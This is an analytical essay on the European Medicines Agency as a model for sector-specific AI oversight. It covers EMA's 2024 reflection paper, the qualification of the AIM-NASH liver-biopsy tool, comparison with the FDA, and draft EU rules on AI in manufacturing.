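# The European Medicines Agency as a model for sector-specific oversight of AI

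## How the European Medicines Agency supervises AI

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), based in Amsterdam, is the European Union body that assesses new medicines for people and animals and monitors their safety after they reach the market. Drug companies now use artificial intelligence at most stages of a medicine's life. EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists the uses that companies have discussed with regulators, from picking drug candidates and trial sites to reading biopsies, inspecting products in the factory and processing reports of side effects.

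EMA has no separate licence for these uses of AI. It mostly applies rules that already governed laboratories, trials and factories, and in September 2024 it published guidance on how those rules bear on AI. This is sector-specific oversight, in which a field's regulator supervises the AI used in that field under the field's own rules. A horizontal law, such as the EU AI Act, covers AI across all sectors. Whether regulators elsewhere could copy EMA's approach depends on how it works in practice, starting with how powers are divided, because EMA has fewer powers than its name suggests.

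### Who decides and who inspects

A company that wants to sell a new medicine across the EU usually sends a single application to EMA. The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), or its veterinary counterpart, assesses the evidence and recommends for or against authorisation. According to EMA's *Authorisation of medicines*, the agency has no authority to allow marketing in EU countries. The European Commission makes the legally binding decision within 67 days of receiving the recommendation, and its authorisation is valid in every member state as well as in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. National authorities handle most generic and non-prescription medicines, under the same data requirements, and decide whether a clinical trial may start.

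EMA has no field inspectors of its own either. EMA's *Compliance* explains that the agency's committees request inspections and national authorities carry them out, at sites anywhere in the world. EMA's *Inspection coordination* (2024) sets out the steps. Someone identifies a need, perhaps because an application is under assessment or because bad practice is suspected. The committee adopts or rejects the request. National inspectors then visit the site, and EMA checks their report and informs the medicine's assessors.

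Medical software as such is outside EMA's remit. A program that helps to manage an individual patient's treatment may count as a medical device, but EMA does not classify it. EMA judges whether the program's output is good enough to support a decision about a medicine. *EMA adopts reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Roussanov and Sideri, 2024) makes the same distinction between EMA, which considers whether the tool can generate robust data, and other authorities, which consider its regulatory status. A device can therefore carry a CE mark, which indicates that it conforms to EU product rules, and still need to meet further requirements before a company may rely on it in a trial.

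### Why older rules cover AI

Much of EMA's control over AI comes from GxP, the good-practice standards for laboratory studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and safety monitoring. The "x" stands for the activity, as in GCP for good clinical practice and GMP for good manufacturing practice. GCP governs how a company designs a trial, records its results and reports them.

Regulators can enforce these standards. After serious findings at a trial site, the CHMP can ask the company to redo its analysis without the patients or sites in question. For manufacturers, the title on *Supervision and Sanctions* in the EU's 2001 directive on medicines requires repeated inspections and includes the principles of good manufacturing practice among its legal requirements. A manufacturing site that fails can receive a non-compliance statement, which bars its medicines from sale in the EU. EMA's *Inspections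 and compliance* reports that European authorities issued 17 of these statements in 2025, compared with 2,436 certificates. Those figures cover all kinds of manufacturing, not AI in particular.

GxP applies to AI without any AI-specific law because its duties attach to the activity and its records, whatever tool the company uses. In a trial that measures whether tumours shrink, for example, the sponsor (the company or institution that runs the trial and is responsible for it) has to show that the measurements are credible and that an inspector can trace them. This duty is the same whether a radiologist takes the measurements by hand or a neural network takes them.

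The weakness of this approach is that a general duty to produce reliable, traceable data does not settle how to test a model with millions of parameters, or whether the model may change during a trial. EMA addressed those questions in its 2024 guidance.

### The 2024 reflection paper

In a reflection paper, EMA states its current thinking without creating legal duties. *EMA adopts reflection paper on AI/ML in drug development* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that the agency released a draft of its paper on AI in July 2023 and received 1,342 comments from 66 stakeholders. The final text, *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (EMA, 2024), covers every model trained from data, whatever its architecture. The agencies aim to complete more specific, formal guidance on AI in clinical development in 2027, according to the notes of a June 2026 meeting with industry (EMA,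 2026).

The draft referred to "high-risk" uses of AI. During the consultation, Health Action International (2023) objected that EMA had not defined these uses and asked for criteria. In the final version, EMA replaced the phrase with two others. "High patient risk" applies where errors affect patient safety. "High regulatory impact" applies where the AI substantially influences a regulatory decision, for example by affecting the main outcome of a late-stage trial. Roussanov and Sideri note that the aim of the change was to avoid confusion with the AI Act, in which "high-risk" is a legal category with its own definition.

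Separate terms for patient risk and regulatory impact are more useful than a single term, because one can be high when the other is low. A model that sets doses in a small early trial can hurt the volunteers even if no regulator relies on its output. A model that scores scans after all the patients have finished the trial can't hurt them, but wrong scores could lead regulators to approve a useless drug. EMA provided the definitions Health Action International had asked for, but each is only a sentence long, with a few examples and no checklist. Companies do most of the classification themselves. EMA expects them to analyse the risk and regulatory impact of every AI application, and recommends that they talk to regulators whenever the impact may be high.

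The sponsor, the applicant for a marketing authorisation, its holder or the manufacturer must always ensure that every algorithm, model, dataset and data-processing pipeline is fit for purpose and meets legal, scientific and GxP standards. EMA warns that these requirements may be stricter than normal practice in data science. The authorisation holder remains responsible after approval, since under EMA's *Pre-authorisation guidance* it keeps its civil and criminal liability.

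A drug company also remains responsible for a model it buys from another company. For uses with high patient risk or high regulatory impact, EMA expects the model's maker to have disclosed its development details through a qualification procedure. In that procedure, the agency judges a method for a stated context of use, meaning the exact task, population, setting and equipment. A vendor that prefers to keep its development details secret is probably a poor supplier for such work.

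### From discovery to safety monitoring

EMA's requirements for an AI model depend on the consequences of an error. It asks for little in drug discovery when poor performance affects only the developer, because it regards the regulatory impact as low. For example, a model that ranks molecules badly wastes the developer's money. But if the developer includes the model's results in the evidence it submits, the standards for non-clinical work apply, and it has to review its models and datasets for bias, including bias against people with less common genotypes.

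Non-clinical development covers the laboratory and animal studies done before human trials. Companies should extend their standard operating procedures to all AI used in these studies, and where good laboratory practice applies, they should consider the OECD's advice on computerised systems and data integrity. They may still develop a model by trial and error as data come in. EMA expects more of them when the model's output affects people or the balance of a medicine's benefits and risks. For example, a company that uses a model to help design the first study in humans may need to fix an analysis plan in advance and test the model on new data.

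Using AI in early clinical trials is often low-risk too, because the results mostly inform the plan for the next trial. The sponsor must still make sure that the estimates are statistically sound, and must interpret exploratory findings in light of how many comparisons were made, since some will look good by chance. Scrutiny increases if the model assigns treatments or sets doses, or if the development programme is small. EMA points out that there may never be a large phase III trial for a rare disease, and the decision may then have to be based on the early data.

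EMA is strictest about pivotal trials, the late-stage trials on which approval mainly rests. It worries about overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that do not hold elsewhere, and about data leakage, in which information from the test data enters development and inflates the test score. Leakage can be hard to spot because the same patient may appear in two databases, or the developers may know the results of earlier trials. The best protection is a fresh test, so EMA wants a model tested on newly collected data, from a setting or population like the one where it will be used, before it can affect something like the trial's main outcome.

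The sponsor must also freeze every model's parameters and describe the whole data pipeline in the statistical analysis plan before the database closes and the analysts learn which patients received the drug. If the sponsor changes the pipeline or a model after opening the data, EMA treats the results as post hoc and unsuitable for confirming that the medicine works. EMA does not accept incremental learning, in which a model keeps updating itself from new data. If the sponsor changes a model during the trial, it must go back to the regulators to amend the plan.

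AI can also become part of how doctors use a medicine, for instance when the official prescribing information refers to an algorithm that selects patients or calculates doses. EMA regards every such use as both high patient risk and high regulatory impact. An error in the algorithm directly affects the patient, so the medicine's safety depends on it. The company therefore has to define in advance which changes would amount to a new dose or a new indication, because regulators must evaluate those before they take effect. Prescribers need guidance that they can judge critically and a fall-back treatment if the system fails.

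The requirements are simpler for product information, such as a leaflet that a language model has drafted or translated. Staff must supervise the work closely and check that the text is factually and syntactically correct before it goes to the regulator, because generative models can produce errors that sound plausible.

In manufacturing, companies follow the established international guidelines on quality risk management, paying attention to patient safety, data integrity and product quality. EMA added little to this in 2024 because a revision of the manufacturing standards was pending. A draft annex on AI has since gone through public consultation.

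EMA is more lenient about AI used to monitor a medicine's safety after approval. A model used to classify reports of side effects, grade their severity or look for warning signals may keep learning while in use. The holder of the authorisation must validate and monitor the model, document its performance and make it part of the company's safety-monitoring system.

EMA doesn't explain why it expects models to be frozen in pivotal trials but not in side-effect monitoring, where a missed safety signal can kill people. The reason is probably that a pivotal trial answers one question once. If the model changes during the trial, early and late patients are measured differently, and a sponsor who can adjust the model after seeing the results can change those results. Side-effect reports keep arriving for as long as a medicine is on sale, and they involve new patients and new combinations of drugs,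 so a model that never changed would slowly get worse at reading them. The requirements also depend more on the kind of evidence than on whether it is collected before or after approval. When a study after approval is a condition of the authorisation, the requirements for pivotal trials, including frozen models, may apply again.

### One model in two roles

Suppose a company trains a neural network to grade scarring in microscope images of liver tissue. It first runs the network on samples treated with several thousand compounds and keeps the few compounds that seem to reduce scarring. If the network grades scarring inaccurately, the company drops effective compounds and pursues ineffective ones. EMA may never see the network's records, and has little reason to ask for them unless the company later cites the screening results in its application.

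A few years later, one of the compounds is in a pivotal trial whose main outcome is the change in scarring between two biopsies, and the company wants to use the same network to grade them. (This example is invented, but companies have brought similar tools to EMA, including ones for scoring liver biopsies, endoscopy videos and arthritis X-rays.) Even if the network's parameters haven't changed, this new use has high regulatory impact, so the company faces a long list of demands.

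The company should talk to regulators while it is still planning the trial. It has to state the context of use and document where the training images came from, how staff labelled and processed them, and whether they represent the patients in the trial. Samples from a compound screen are very unlikely to represent those patients, so the company will probably need to retrain the network. The developers then test the retrained network once on a set of images they have kept apart. If it fails, they must test the improved network on a completely new set. Once it passes, the company tests it on newly collected biopsies, ideally against pass marks it has set beforehand.

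The company then freezes the network and includes it in the statistical analysis plan. If the hospitals change their scanners or the company updates the software the network runs on, the company must evaluate performance again unless the change is trivial. EMA or the national authorities may ask for the full architecture, the development logs and the training data when they assess the trial or marketing application, or during an inspection.

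Nobody can fully trace how such a network reaches a grade. EMA prefers transparent models but accepts that several of the best-performing architectures are black boxes. The company may use one if it shows that transparent models perform unsatisfactorily or are not robust enough. Read literally, this means that a small advantage for the black box would not be enough if a transparent model did the job. Sommer and Chatzidimitriadou, in *European Regulator Clarifies Guidance on the Use of AI*, read the condition as mainly about showing human oversight, which seems too loose. EMA asks for the comparison with transparent models, detailed records of training and testing, and a plan to monitor the model and manage the risks of its opacity. For an image model, it also wants, whenever possible, maps of the regions that drove each result, so that a reviewer can check that the network graded scar tissue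 and not a smudge on the slide.

A company can avoid part of this by using a method that EMA has already qualified for the same context of use. In March 2025 the CHMP issued its first qualification opinion on an AI tool, which, according to EMA's *Artificial intelligence*, helps pathologists read liver biopsies.

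## The case for governing AI through existing medicines rules

EMA reviewed that liver-biopsy tool under a procedure it has run since 2008, and nobody had to pass a new law first. People who want existing regulators to oversee AI think other fields could work the same way. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The harm an AI model can do depends on what people use it for.
2. The regulator of a field knows that field's uses better than a general AI regulator would.
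3. That regulator already has standards of evidence, access to inspectors and an approval it can withhold.
4. So it can govern AI in its field without a new regime.

The claim that harm depends on how AI is used fits medicines well, since the same network for grading liver scars can do little damage when screening compounds and a lot in a pivotal trial. A general AI regulator would probably need to hire people who understand liver trials to tell which errors matter. But EMA has less power than the case for using medicines rules suggests, because national authorities carry out inspections and the European Commission makes the final decision on approval.

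Some companies seem to agree. EMA's list of AI uses includes automated visual inspection in factories, with the comment that the guardrails in good manufacturing practice reduce many of the general risks of AI. The comment comes from a 2024 survey, apparently of companies, which have an interest in avoiding extra rules.

A regulator can have experts, inspectors and a veto and still not know how to tell a good neural network from a bad one, so having them does not establish that existing medicines rules are enough to govern AI. The liver tool, AIM-NASH, is the best test so far of whether EMA can make that judgment, because EMA published the evidence in detail.

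### How EMA qualifies a method

Qualification is voluntary and open to anyone with a new method for producing evidence about medicines. Under EMA's *Qualification of novel methodologies (QoNM) for medicinal product development* (2026), the method must be useful to many drug developers, and a company that owns it must make it broadly available to them. The owner can ask for advice on how to test the method, or for an opinion on whether it is acceptable in a stated context of use.

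A team of at least five experts reviews the evidence, and the applicant receives a list of issues and attends a discussion meeting. If the CHMP is satisfied, it publishes a draft opinion for six weeks of comment before adopting the final one. The standard timetable is 220 days, but applicants can pause it to produce more data.

An applicant whose evidence falls short gets a confidential letter of advice instead, and EMA publishes only basic facts such as the applicant's name and the intended use. Outsiders therefore learn much less about the failures than about the successes, which makes it hard to judge how strict the procedure is.

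PathAI, a Boston company, owns AIM-NASH. According to EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), PathAI took advice on its development plan in 2021 and applied for an opinion in June 2023. It answered two lists of issues, and the CHMP adopted the final opinion on 27 February 2025, about 20 months after the application.

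### Training and locking AIM-NASH

MASH, formerly called NASH, is a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. In trials of new treatments, pathologists grade four features of a biopsy: steatosis (fat) from 0 to 3, lobular inflammation from 0 to 3, ballooning (swollen liver cells) from 0 to 2, and fibrosis (scarring) from 0 to 4. Pathologists often disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier grades, which can hide a drug's effect.

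PathAI trained its models on slides from completed trials, including some in hepatitis B and another liver disease. According to EMA, 76 pathologists marked features on the slides, producing 116,346 annotations. Convolutional neural networks learned from these annotations to label each pixel. Graph neural networks, which work with the relations between parts of an image, then learned from ten liver pathologists' scores to turn the labelled images into grades. The graph networks also estimated each pathologist's bias, such as a habit of grading too high, and the finished tool leaves that bias out of its grades.

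PathAI first tested the models on 632 cases from a trial it had not used for training. EMA's summary describes the pass marks for this test as predefined, but according to the detailed account, PathAI had not documented them beforehand. It did set pass marks beforehand for the next test, on 250 cases from other trials. The models passed, and PathAI locked them. It later made three revisions that it classed as low-risk, and EMA accepted this.

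PathAI then checked that the locked model gave the same results on the platform used for trials as it had in development, and that pathologists could grade digital slides as well as glass ones. Next, it tested the algorithm without a pathologist. When technicians scanned the same slides on three different days, the algorithm gave the same grade 93% to 96% of the time. Across three sites, scanners and operators, agreement fell to between 85% and 91%, and only agreement on ballooning was clearly above PathAI's target of 85%. Pairs of pathologists in the same study agreed on only 45% to 70% of grades.

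PathAI also tested the coloured overlays that show pathologists where the algorithm has found each feature. The ballooning overlay missed its target, so EMA concluded that this study had formally failed. EMA still accepted the tool, because the overlays are an extra aid and pathologists read the slides themselves.

### Weighted kappa

The remaining results use weighted kappa, a measure of how far two sets of grades agree beyond what chance would produce. With k possible grades, the version PathAI used is:

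κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼoᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = |i − j| / (k − 1)

Here oᵢⱼ is the share of slides that one reader grades i and the other grades j, and eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance if the readers graded independently but used each grade as often as they actually did. The weight w is a penalty that grows with the distance between the two grades. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

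Suppose two pathologists grade ballooning on nine slides, and each gives the grades 0, 1 and 2 three times. They agree on five slides and differ by one grade on the other four. A one-grade gap has a penalty of 0.5 and a two-grade gap has a penalty of 1, so the observed total is 2. By chance, each of the nine possible pairs of grades would be expected once. Four of those pairs differ by one grade and two differ by two grades, for a total of 4. Kappa is therefore 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the pathologists had agreed on seven slides and differed by two grades on the other two.

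### The clinical validation

In the clinical validation, PathAI tested the tool as trials would use it, with a pathologist reviewing its scores. It used 1,501 biopsy samples from three completed trials of different drugs, and each sample was due to receive three kinds of reading:

- **Ground truth:** two expert liver pathologists graded the sample, and a third settled disagreements.
- **Individual manual reads:** at least three pathologists, from a group of eight, graded it alone without AI.
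- **AI-assisted read:** one of six pathologists reviewed the grades that AIM-NASH proposed.

PathAI then used a statistic called kappa to measure how well the manual and AI-assisted reads agreed with the ground truth. AI-assisted readers only had to be "non-inferior" to manual readers, which meant that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference in kappa had to stay above −0.1. PathAI chose this margin because it is half the width of the bands statisticians usually use to describe kappa (0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate", for example), and because expert pathologists differ from each other by about that much. EMA had discussed the margin with PathAI during the earlier advice.

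| Feature | AI-assisted kappa | Manual kappa | Difference (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) | Non-inferior |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) | Superior |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) | Superior |
| Fibrosis | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) | Non-inferior |

AIM-NASH helped with inflammation and ballooning, where pathologists disagree most. It made practically no difference for fat and scarring.

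Comparing AIM-NASH with individual pathologists is a fairly easy test, because in a real trial the tool and one pathologist would replace a panel of three. EMA raised this, and PathAI supplied an extra analysis against a panel's median scores. AIM-NASH performed slightly worse than the panel but within the margin. EMA's public announcement said that the tool measures disease with less variability than a three-pathologist consensus. The main results can't support that claim, because they compare the tool with pathologists working alone.

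The tool is also weaker on mild disease, and PathAI had few examples of it. Only 0.9% of the validation samples had no fibrosis. When EMA looked at how well readers separated fibrosis stages 0 and 1 from the rest, the lower end of the interval for the difference was −0.129, which missed the margin. AI-assisted readers were 9.3 percentage points better at recognising stages 2 and 3 but 8.6 points worse at ruling them out. MASH trials mostly enrol patients at stage 2 or above, so this could lead them to enrol some ineligible patients. EMA was unsure whether the pattern was real or due to chance.

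PathAI also used the algorithm alone to re-score five finished trials. In a trial of pegbelfermin, the algorithm's scores showed a statistically significant benefit and the pathologist's scores did not. In a trial of semaglutide, the lower doses looked less effective under the algorithm's scores than under the pathologists'. The changes went in both directions, which reassured EMA. But five trials are not many, and the pegbelfermin result means that the choice between algorithm and pathologist can decide whether a drug appears to work.

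Overall, the review supports the claim that a medicines regulator can apply its evidence standards to AI. EMA found the model's weak points using tools from drug trials, such as an expert reference panel, a non-inferiority margin and checks on missing data.

### A narrow approval

The CHMP accepted AIM-NASH only for phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials, as an aid to a single central pathologist who selects patients or measures outcomes. The pathologist must check that the sample is usable, look for other abnormalities and accept or reject each of the tool's four scores. The laboratory must scan the slides on an Aperio AT2 scanner. The opinion covers only the locked version of the tool and excludes its use to judge whether patients have developed cirrhosis as a trial's final outcome.

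The pathologist provides only a loose check on the tool. Under the workflow that PathAI proposed and EMA found acceptable, a pathologist whose score differs from the tool's by one grade still accepts the tool's score. Only a gap of two grades sends the slide to a second pathologist. In the clinical validation, one-grade gaps occurred in 15% to 22% of cases and two-grade gaps in fewer than 2%. Yet a single grade can matter a great deal. In the phase 3 trial of resmetirom, an improvement of one fibrosis stage counted as a success if the disease had not otherwise worsened.

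The algorithm also did almost as well alone as with a pathologist (for fibrosis, a kappa of 0.64 against 0.65). Human review therefore seems to be mainly a safeguard against bad slides and gross errors. EMA advises drug companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect differs between AI and human scoring.

### What happens when the tool changes

People often worry that if regulators approve a fixed version of an AI model, its owner will want to improve it. When the CHMP adopted the AIM-NASH opinion, EMA had no procedure for changing a qualification. It told drug companies to document every change to the tool, including minor ones, in each marketing application that relied on it. If major changes accumulated, PathAI might have to seek qualification again. EMA also pointed out that a model can get worse without any change to its code, for example when laboratories adopt different scanners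 or procedures. It said PathAI's plans might not fully cover this.

Under EMA's June 2026 guidance, the owner of a qualified method can now submit new validation results and ask for an updated opinion, which the agency publishes alongside the old one. New applicants must also propose a plan for monitoring the method and controlling its versions, and the opinion will include the plan once the CHMP has agreed to it.

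This answers only part of the objection. The follow-up takes as long as an initial request and is subject to the same fee rules, so it is a slow way to approve a modest improvement. According to EMA's *Future-proofing Qualification of Novel Methodologies (QoNM)* (2026), owners also choose whether to request an updated opinion after major changes, while anyone who uses the method is responsible for monitoring its performance. A drug company that buys AIM-NASH therefore has to show that the version it used still performs as the CHMP accepted, even though PathAI controls the model.

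### How many AI cases reach EMA

Qualification opinions like the one for AIM-NASH are rare. The cumulative list in EMA's 2025 AI Observatory report has 56 entries, 20 of them new in 2025, though the report gives no total for the AI uses EMA has discussed with companies. Twelve entries come from formal scientific advice or qualification procedures, and of these only AIM-NASH led to a qualification opinion. The other 44 come from early meetings and surveys, and none of the 56 comes from a marketing authorisation application.

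EMA's list is not meant to be complete, and some entries cover several meetings. For comparison, Lenarczyk, Minssen and colleagues (2025) report in *The future of AI regulation in drug development* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received more than 500 submissions with AI components by autumn 2024. The two figures count different things, but the gap suggests that the list leaves out a lot.

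This is a problem for the argument, because much of a medicines regulator's strength comes from its power to withhold approval. The list contains no example of EMA using that power over an AI model. It mostly records companies asking early what the agency would accept. Those conversations may well prevent bad uses of AI, but outsiders can't check because most of the entries are confidential.

### EMA and the FDA

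The FDA also governs AI in drug development through existing medicines rules, but Lenarczyk and colleagues argue that its approach differs from EMA's. They describe EMA's approach as structured, because it sets expectations in advance for each stage of development and adjusts them to the risk. The FDA has preferred to judge individual cases through dialogue with companies and to remain free to depart from its own guidance. One reason may be that the US Supreme Court has become more willing to scrutinise formal agency rules.

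On this account, the EMA offers companies a more predictable route to market but asks for more documentation and validation at the start, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. The FDA's approach is cheaper at first, but companies are less sure what the agency will eventually ask for, and its private discussions with one firm don't help other firms.

The contrast is real but Lenarczyk and colleagues probably overstate it. EMA's review of AIM-NASH was about as case-by-case as regulation gets. The FDA, meanwhile, has proposed a more structured method of its own. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out seven steps for establishing that a model is credible. The company would:

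1. define the question it wants to answer;
2. define the model's context of use;
3. assess the risk of the model;
4. plan how to establish its credibility;
5. carry out the plan;
6. document the results and any departures from the plan;
7. decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

The DiMe Society, a digital medicine organisation, explains that model risk depends on how much a model's output counts relative to other evidence and on the consequences of a wrong decision. AIM-NASH would therefore be high-risk if its fibrosis score were the main outcome of a pivotal trial. EMA would classify it in much the same way, as having high regulatory impact.

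The FDA published this guidance as a draft in January 2025, and the US health department's website still listed it as a draft in July 2026. Lenarczyk and colleagues had warned that the Trump administration's review of AI policy could weaken or delay it.

Their concern about small firms also applies more to toolmakers than to drug companies. When EMA qualifies a tool, its maker pays for the main validation once and many drug companies can use the result, including small ones that could never run a 1,501-sample study. PathAI depended on slides from trials run by Gilead, Novo Nordisk, Bristol Myers Squibb and others, and a small toolmaker without such partners would struggle to match its evidence.

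Lenarczyk and colleagues describe three possible futures. In "pragmatic convergence", companies follow EMA's requirements everywhere because these will probably satisfy the FDA too. In "strategic divergence", they use AI more heavily in US applications and keep to traditional methods in Europe, which costs more. In the third, which worries them most, the combined demands of the two regulators discourage companies, especially small ones, from using AI at all.

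The agencies have since moved somewhat closer together. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that they issued ten joint principles in January 2026, including a risk-based approach across a product's whole life. These principles are too general to commit either agency to accepting the other's evidence. Still, convergence seems the most likely outcome for a tool like AIM-NASH, because a company with one locked model and one costly set of slides has little reason to validate the model twice to different standards.

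## The objections that the guidance is non-binding, vague or too rigid

The EMA's 2024 reflection paper creates no legal duties, and neither do the ten principles the agency published with the FDA in January 2026. Companies that want to follow the guidance complain that it is too general. They also complain that a draft on AI in manufacturing is so strict that it would exclude useful technology.

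### Whether guidance without legal force matters

A drug company can ignore the reflection paper without breaking the law. The paper doesn't bind EMA either, so a company that follows every recommendation has no guarantee that the agency will accept its results. The joint principles are weaker still, because nobody could enforce them while their vocabulary is unsettled. According to EMA's notes of a February 2026 meeting with industry, the two agencies are still working on a shared glossary of AI terms, which will have to allow for different legal definitions.

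The usual reply is that the law behind the guidance is binding. A company must prove that its medicine works before selling it. If the company lets a model keep learning during a pivotal trial, EMA doesn't need to show that it violated the reflection paper. The CHMP can find the evidence unconvincing and recommend against approval, which is a worse prospect than most fines for a company that has spent years on a trial.

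This reply has a gap. The results in a submission still have to be accurate, but an assessor who doesn't know that a model produced them can't check the model or ask for its test records. At the February meeting, industry associations asked what regulators expect them to disclose when a submission contains AI-generated content, so some companies apparently don't know.

Regulators can also punish bad manufacturing under old rules, as a recent American case shows. In October 2025, FDA investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The firm told them it had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. When the investigators pointed out that it had sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, the firm replied that the AI agent had never told it this was required.

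In the warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), dated 2 April, FDA cited the firm for failing to review the documents its AI had written. It relied on 21 CFR 211.22(c), a general rule on the responsibilities of a manufacturer's quality unit. If the firm resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person in that unit must review and clear the output. Uncorrected violations could lead to seizure of the products or an injunction. The trade magazine Manufacturing Chemist describes the letter as probably the first enforcement action to name AI misuse as a manufacturing deficiency.

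The case supports the reply only weakly. The investigators also found insects and filth in the building. The firm had not tested its finished products for microbes, and its range included unapproved remedies for shingles and genital herpes. The FDA would almost certainly have cited the firm even if it had not used AI, and the firm had already stopped production. The investigators did not need to understand neural networks to see that the firm had not checked its paperwork. An inspector would find it much harder to spot a badly tested model in a clean, well-run factory.

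### What the Biotech Act would change

The European Commission wants to give EMA's AI guidance a basis in law. In December 2025 it proposed a European Biotech Act, mainly to make the EU's health biotechnology sector more competitive, according to *European biotech act* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). Article 31 of the proposal (European Commission, *European Biotech Act*, 2025) would require EMA to publish and update guidance on AI and other advanced technologies in the development, manufacture and monitoring of medicines. EMA would also have to issue guidance on using AI in the authorisation procedure.

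EMA's meeting notes describe these as "legally binding expectations". The phrase is easy to misread because the duty would fall on EMA, and Article 31 calls the guidance itself "non-binding". A company that ignored it would be in the same legal position as one that ignores the reflection paper today.

Article 31 would do more to change who has to agree to the guidance. EMA could publish it only in agreement with theOmmission, including its AI Office, which helps to run the AI Act. The guidance would have to be fully consistent with that Act. For clinical trials, EMA would also need agreement, where appropriate, from three groups that coordinate policy on trials, medical devices and AI.

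This should reduce the risk that a company gets contradictory advice from different authorities. But it would also give the people who administer the horizontal law something close to a veto over what the medicines regulator recommends. Guidance that needs so many approvals will probably take longer to write and may well be vaguer.

Article 31 is part of a regulation that is still only a proposal. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that on 16 June 2026 health ministers agreed a position on a companion directive but held only a first debate on the regulation. In July, a working party of the Council of the EU was still examining the regulation's clinical trial provisions. Save Our Seeds' *GM microbes* (2026) reports that Parliament adopted a position in November and that negotiations would start on 7 December, but these concern the rules on modified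 microbes. EMA has said it will start work on the guidance before the Act becomes law.

The EU has also been reforming its general medicines law, separately from the Biotech Act. EMA (2026) welcomed the publication of the new legislation on 3 December. EMA's guidance gets its force from the law it helps companies follow, so the agency will probably have to check its AI guidance against the new text.

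### Whether the guidance is too vague

At the February meeting, six industry associations asked EMA and national regulators for practical guidance beyond high-level principles. They wanted templates, checklists or examples showing what evidence, validation and documentation a company needs when it uses AI. They also asked which uses of generative AI are acceptable in submissions, and when a decision-support tool counts as a medical device.

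Critics who call the guidance vague have a point. A company might use a model to flag suspicious entries in its trial data and have staff decide which ones to correct. Whether this has high regulatory impact depends on how many entries the model flags, how often staff overrule it, and whether the corrections change the trial's result. The reflection paper's one-sentence definition doesn't settle the question, and EMA advises companies to ask in such cases. A large company has a department to handle this, but a small one may decide it is easier not to use the model.

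The regulators replied that companies should not expect too much detail. They said guidance can suggest approaches, but sponsors and applicants are responsible for complying with the law. They added that very detailed rules may not be feasible because many questions depend on context. They were still listening to what industry needed and had no position yet on the individual requests.

This is a good answer if companies are asking for universal pass marks. The 0.1 margin in the AIM-NASH validation, for example, would mean nothing for a model that measures tumours in millimetres.

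This is a poor answer to the request for templates and examples, because a form for recording the source of training images would look much the same for images of livers and of joints. EMA could also publish anonymised accounts of the AI uses it has already discussed with companies. EMA is at least planning a question-and-answer document on AI in safety monitoring, which seems closer to what the associations want.

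### Do unclear rules keep AI out of clinical work?

A stronger version of the complaint is that companies avoid AI in clinical work because they don't know how to validate it. The evidence is a count of AI use cases in drug development, of which 76% were in molecule discovery and only 3% in the analysis of clinical outcomes.

The gap would probably exist even if the rules were perfectly clear. EMA asks for much more in pivotal trials than in discovery, so a company that understood every requirement might still decide that using AI in a trial wasn't worth it. Strict rules would have deterred that company, so explaining them better wouldn't change its mind.

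There are other explanations that have little to do with regulation. Mistakes do less harm in discovery, while a trial gives the company one chance to measure the outcome. Many clinical outcomes, such as death or blood pressure, don't need AI to measure them. Companies also work on many more molecules than they take into trials, so a count of use cases will be skewed towards discovery anyway.

A better test would compare similar clinical uses, some where the regulator has settled the rules and some where it hasn't. For example, if AI scoring of biopsies spread quickly in MASH trials after EMA accepted AIM-NASH, but not in other diseases where pathologists also grade biopsies, that would be decent evidence that clarity matters. Unclear rules probably deter some companies, but the 76% and 3% figures can't show how many.

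### The draft rules on manufacturing

Clearer rules can also be more restrictive. The associations that asked for checklists in February also objected to draft Annex 22, a proposed addition to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice. They asked regulators to be more flexible about AI in manufacturing, including the possible use of large language models in critical tasks. EMA's inspectors' working group wrote the draft with PIC/S, an international network of inspection authorities, and the Commission published it for consultation in July 2025.

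PIC/S's six-page draft *Annex 22* covers AI models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The models must be static (frozen) and deterministic, meaning that identical inputs always give identical outputs. Manufacturers should not use any other kind of model in these applications, and the draft explicitly rules out generative AI and large language models. Manufacturers may use these in non-critical applications if qualified staff make sure the output is suitable.

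Despite this wording, the annex would not strictly be a ban. IntuitionLabs (2026), which sells AI services to drug companies, notes that the binding duties come from EU legislation and the manufacturing guide helps to interpret them. A manufacturer could in theory persuade an inspector that its language model was safe, but few are likely to try, because they would be arguing against the inspectors' own text with their manufacturing certificates at stake.

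The draft works well for systems such as a camera that checks glass vials for cracks. The manufacturer would describe the common and rare defects the system might meet and set pass marks before testing. It would then test the model on vials that were not used in training. Staff who had seen the test vials could not help train the model. If the company was too small to separate the roles, they could help, but only alongside a colleague who had not seen those vials.

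During testing, the system would record which features of each image led it to reject a vial, and experts would check that these made sense. The manufacturer would consider having the model return "undecided" when its confidence in a result was very low. After any change to the model or the camera, the manufacturer would have to test again or justify not doing so.

The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. This requirement is difficult to meet even here, because the manufacturer needs to know how many cracked vials its human inspectors miss. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that most organisations have never measured this.

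### Why a hosted language model fails

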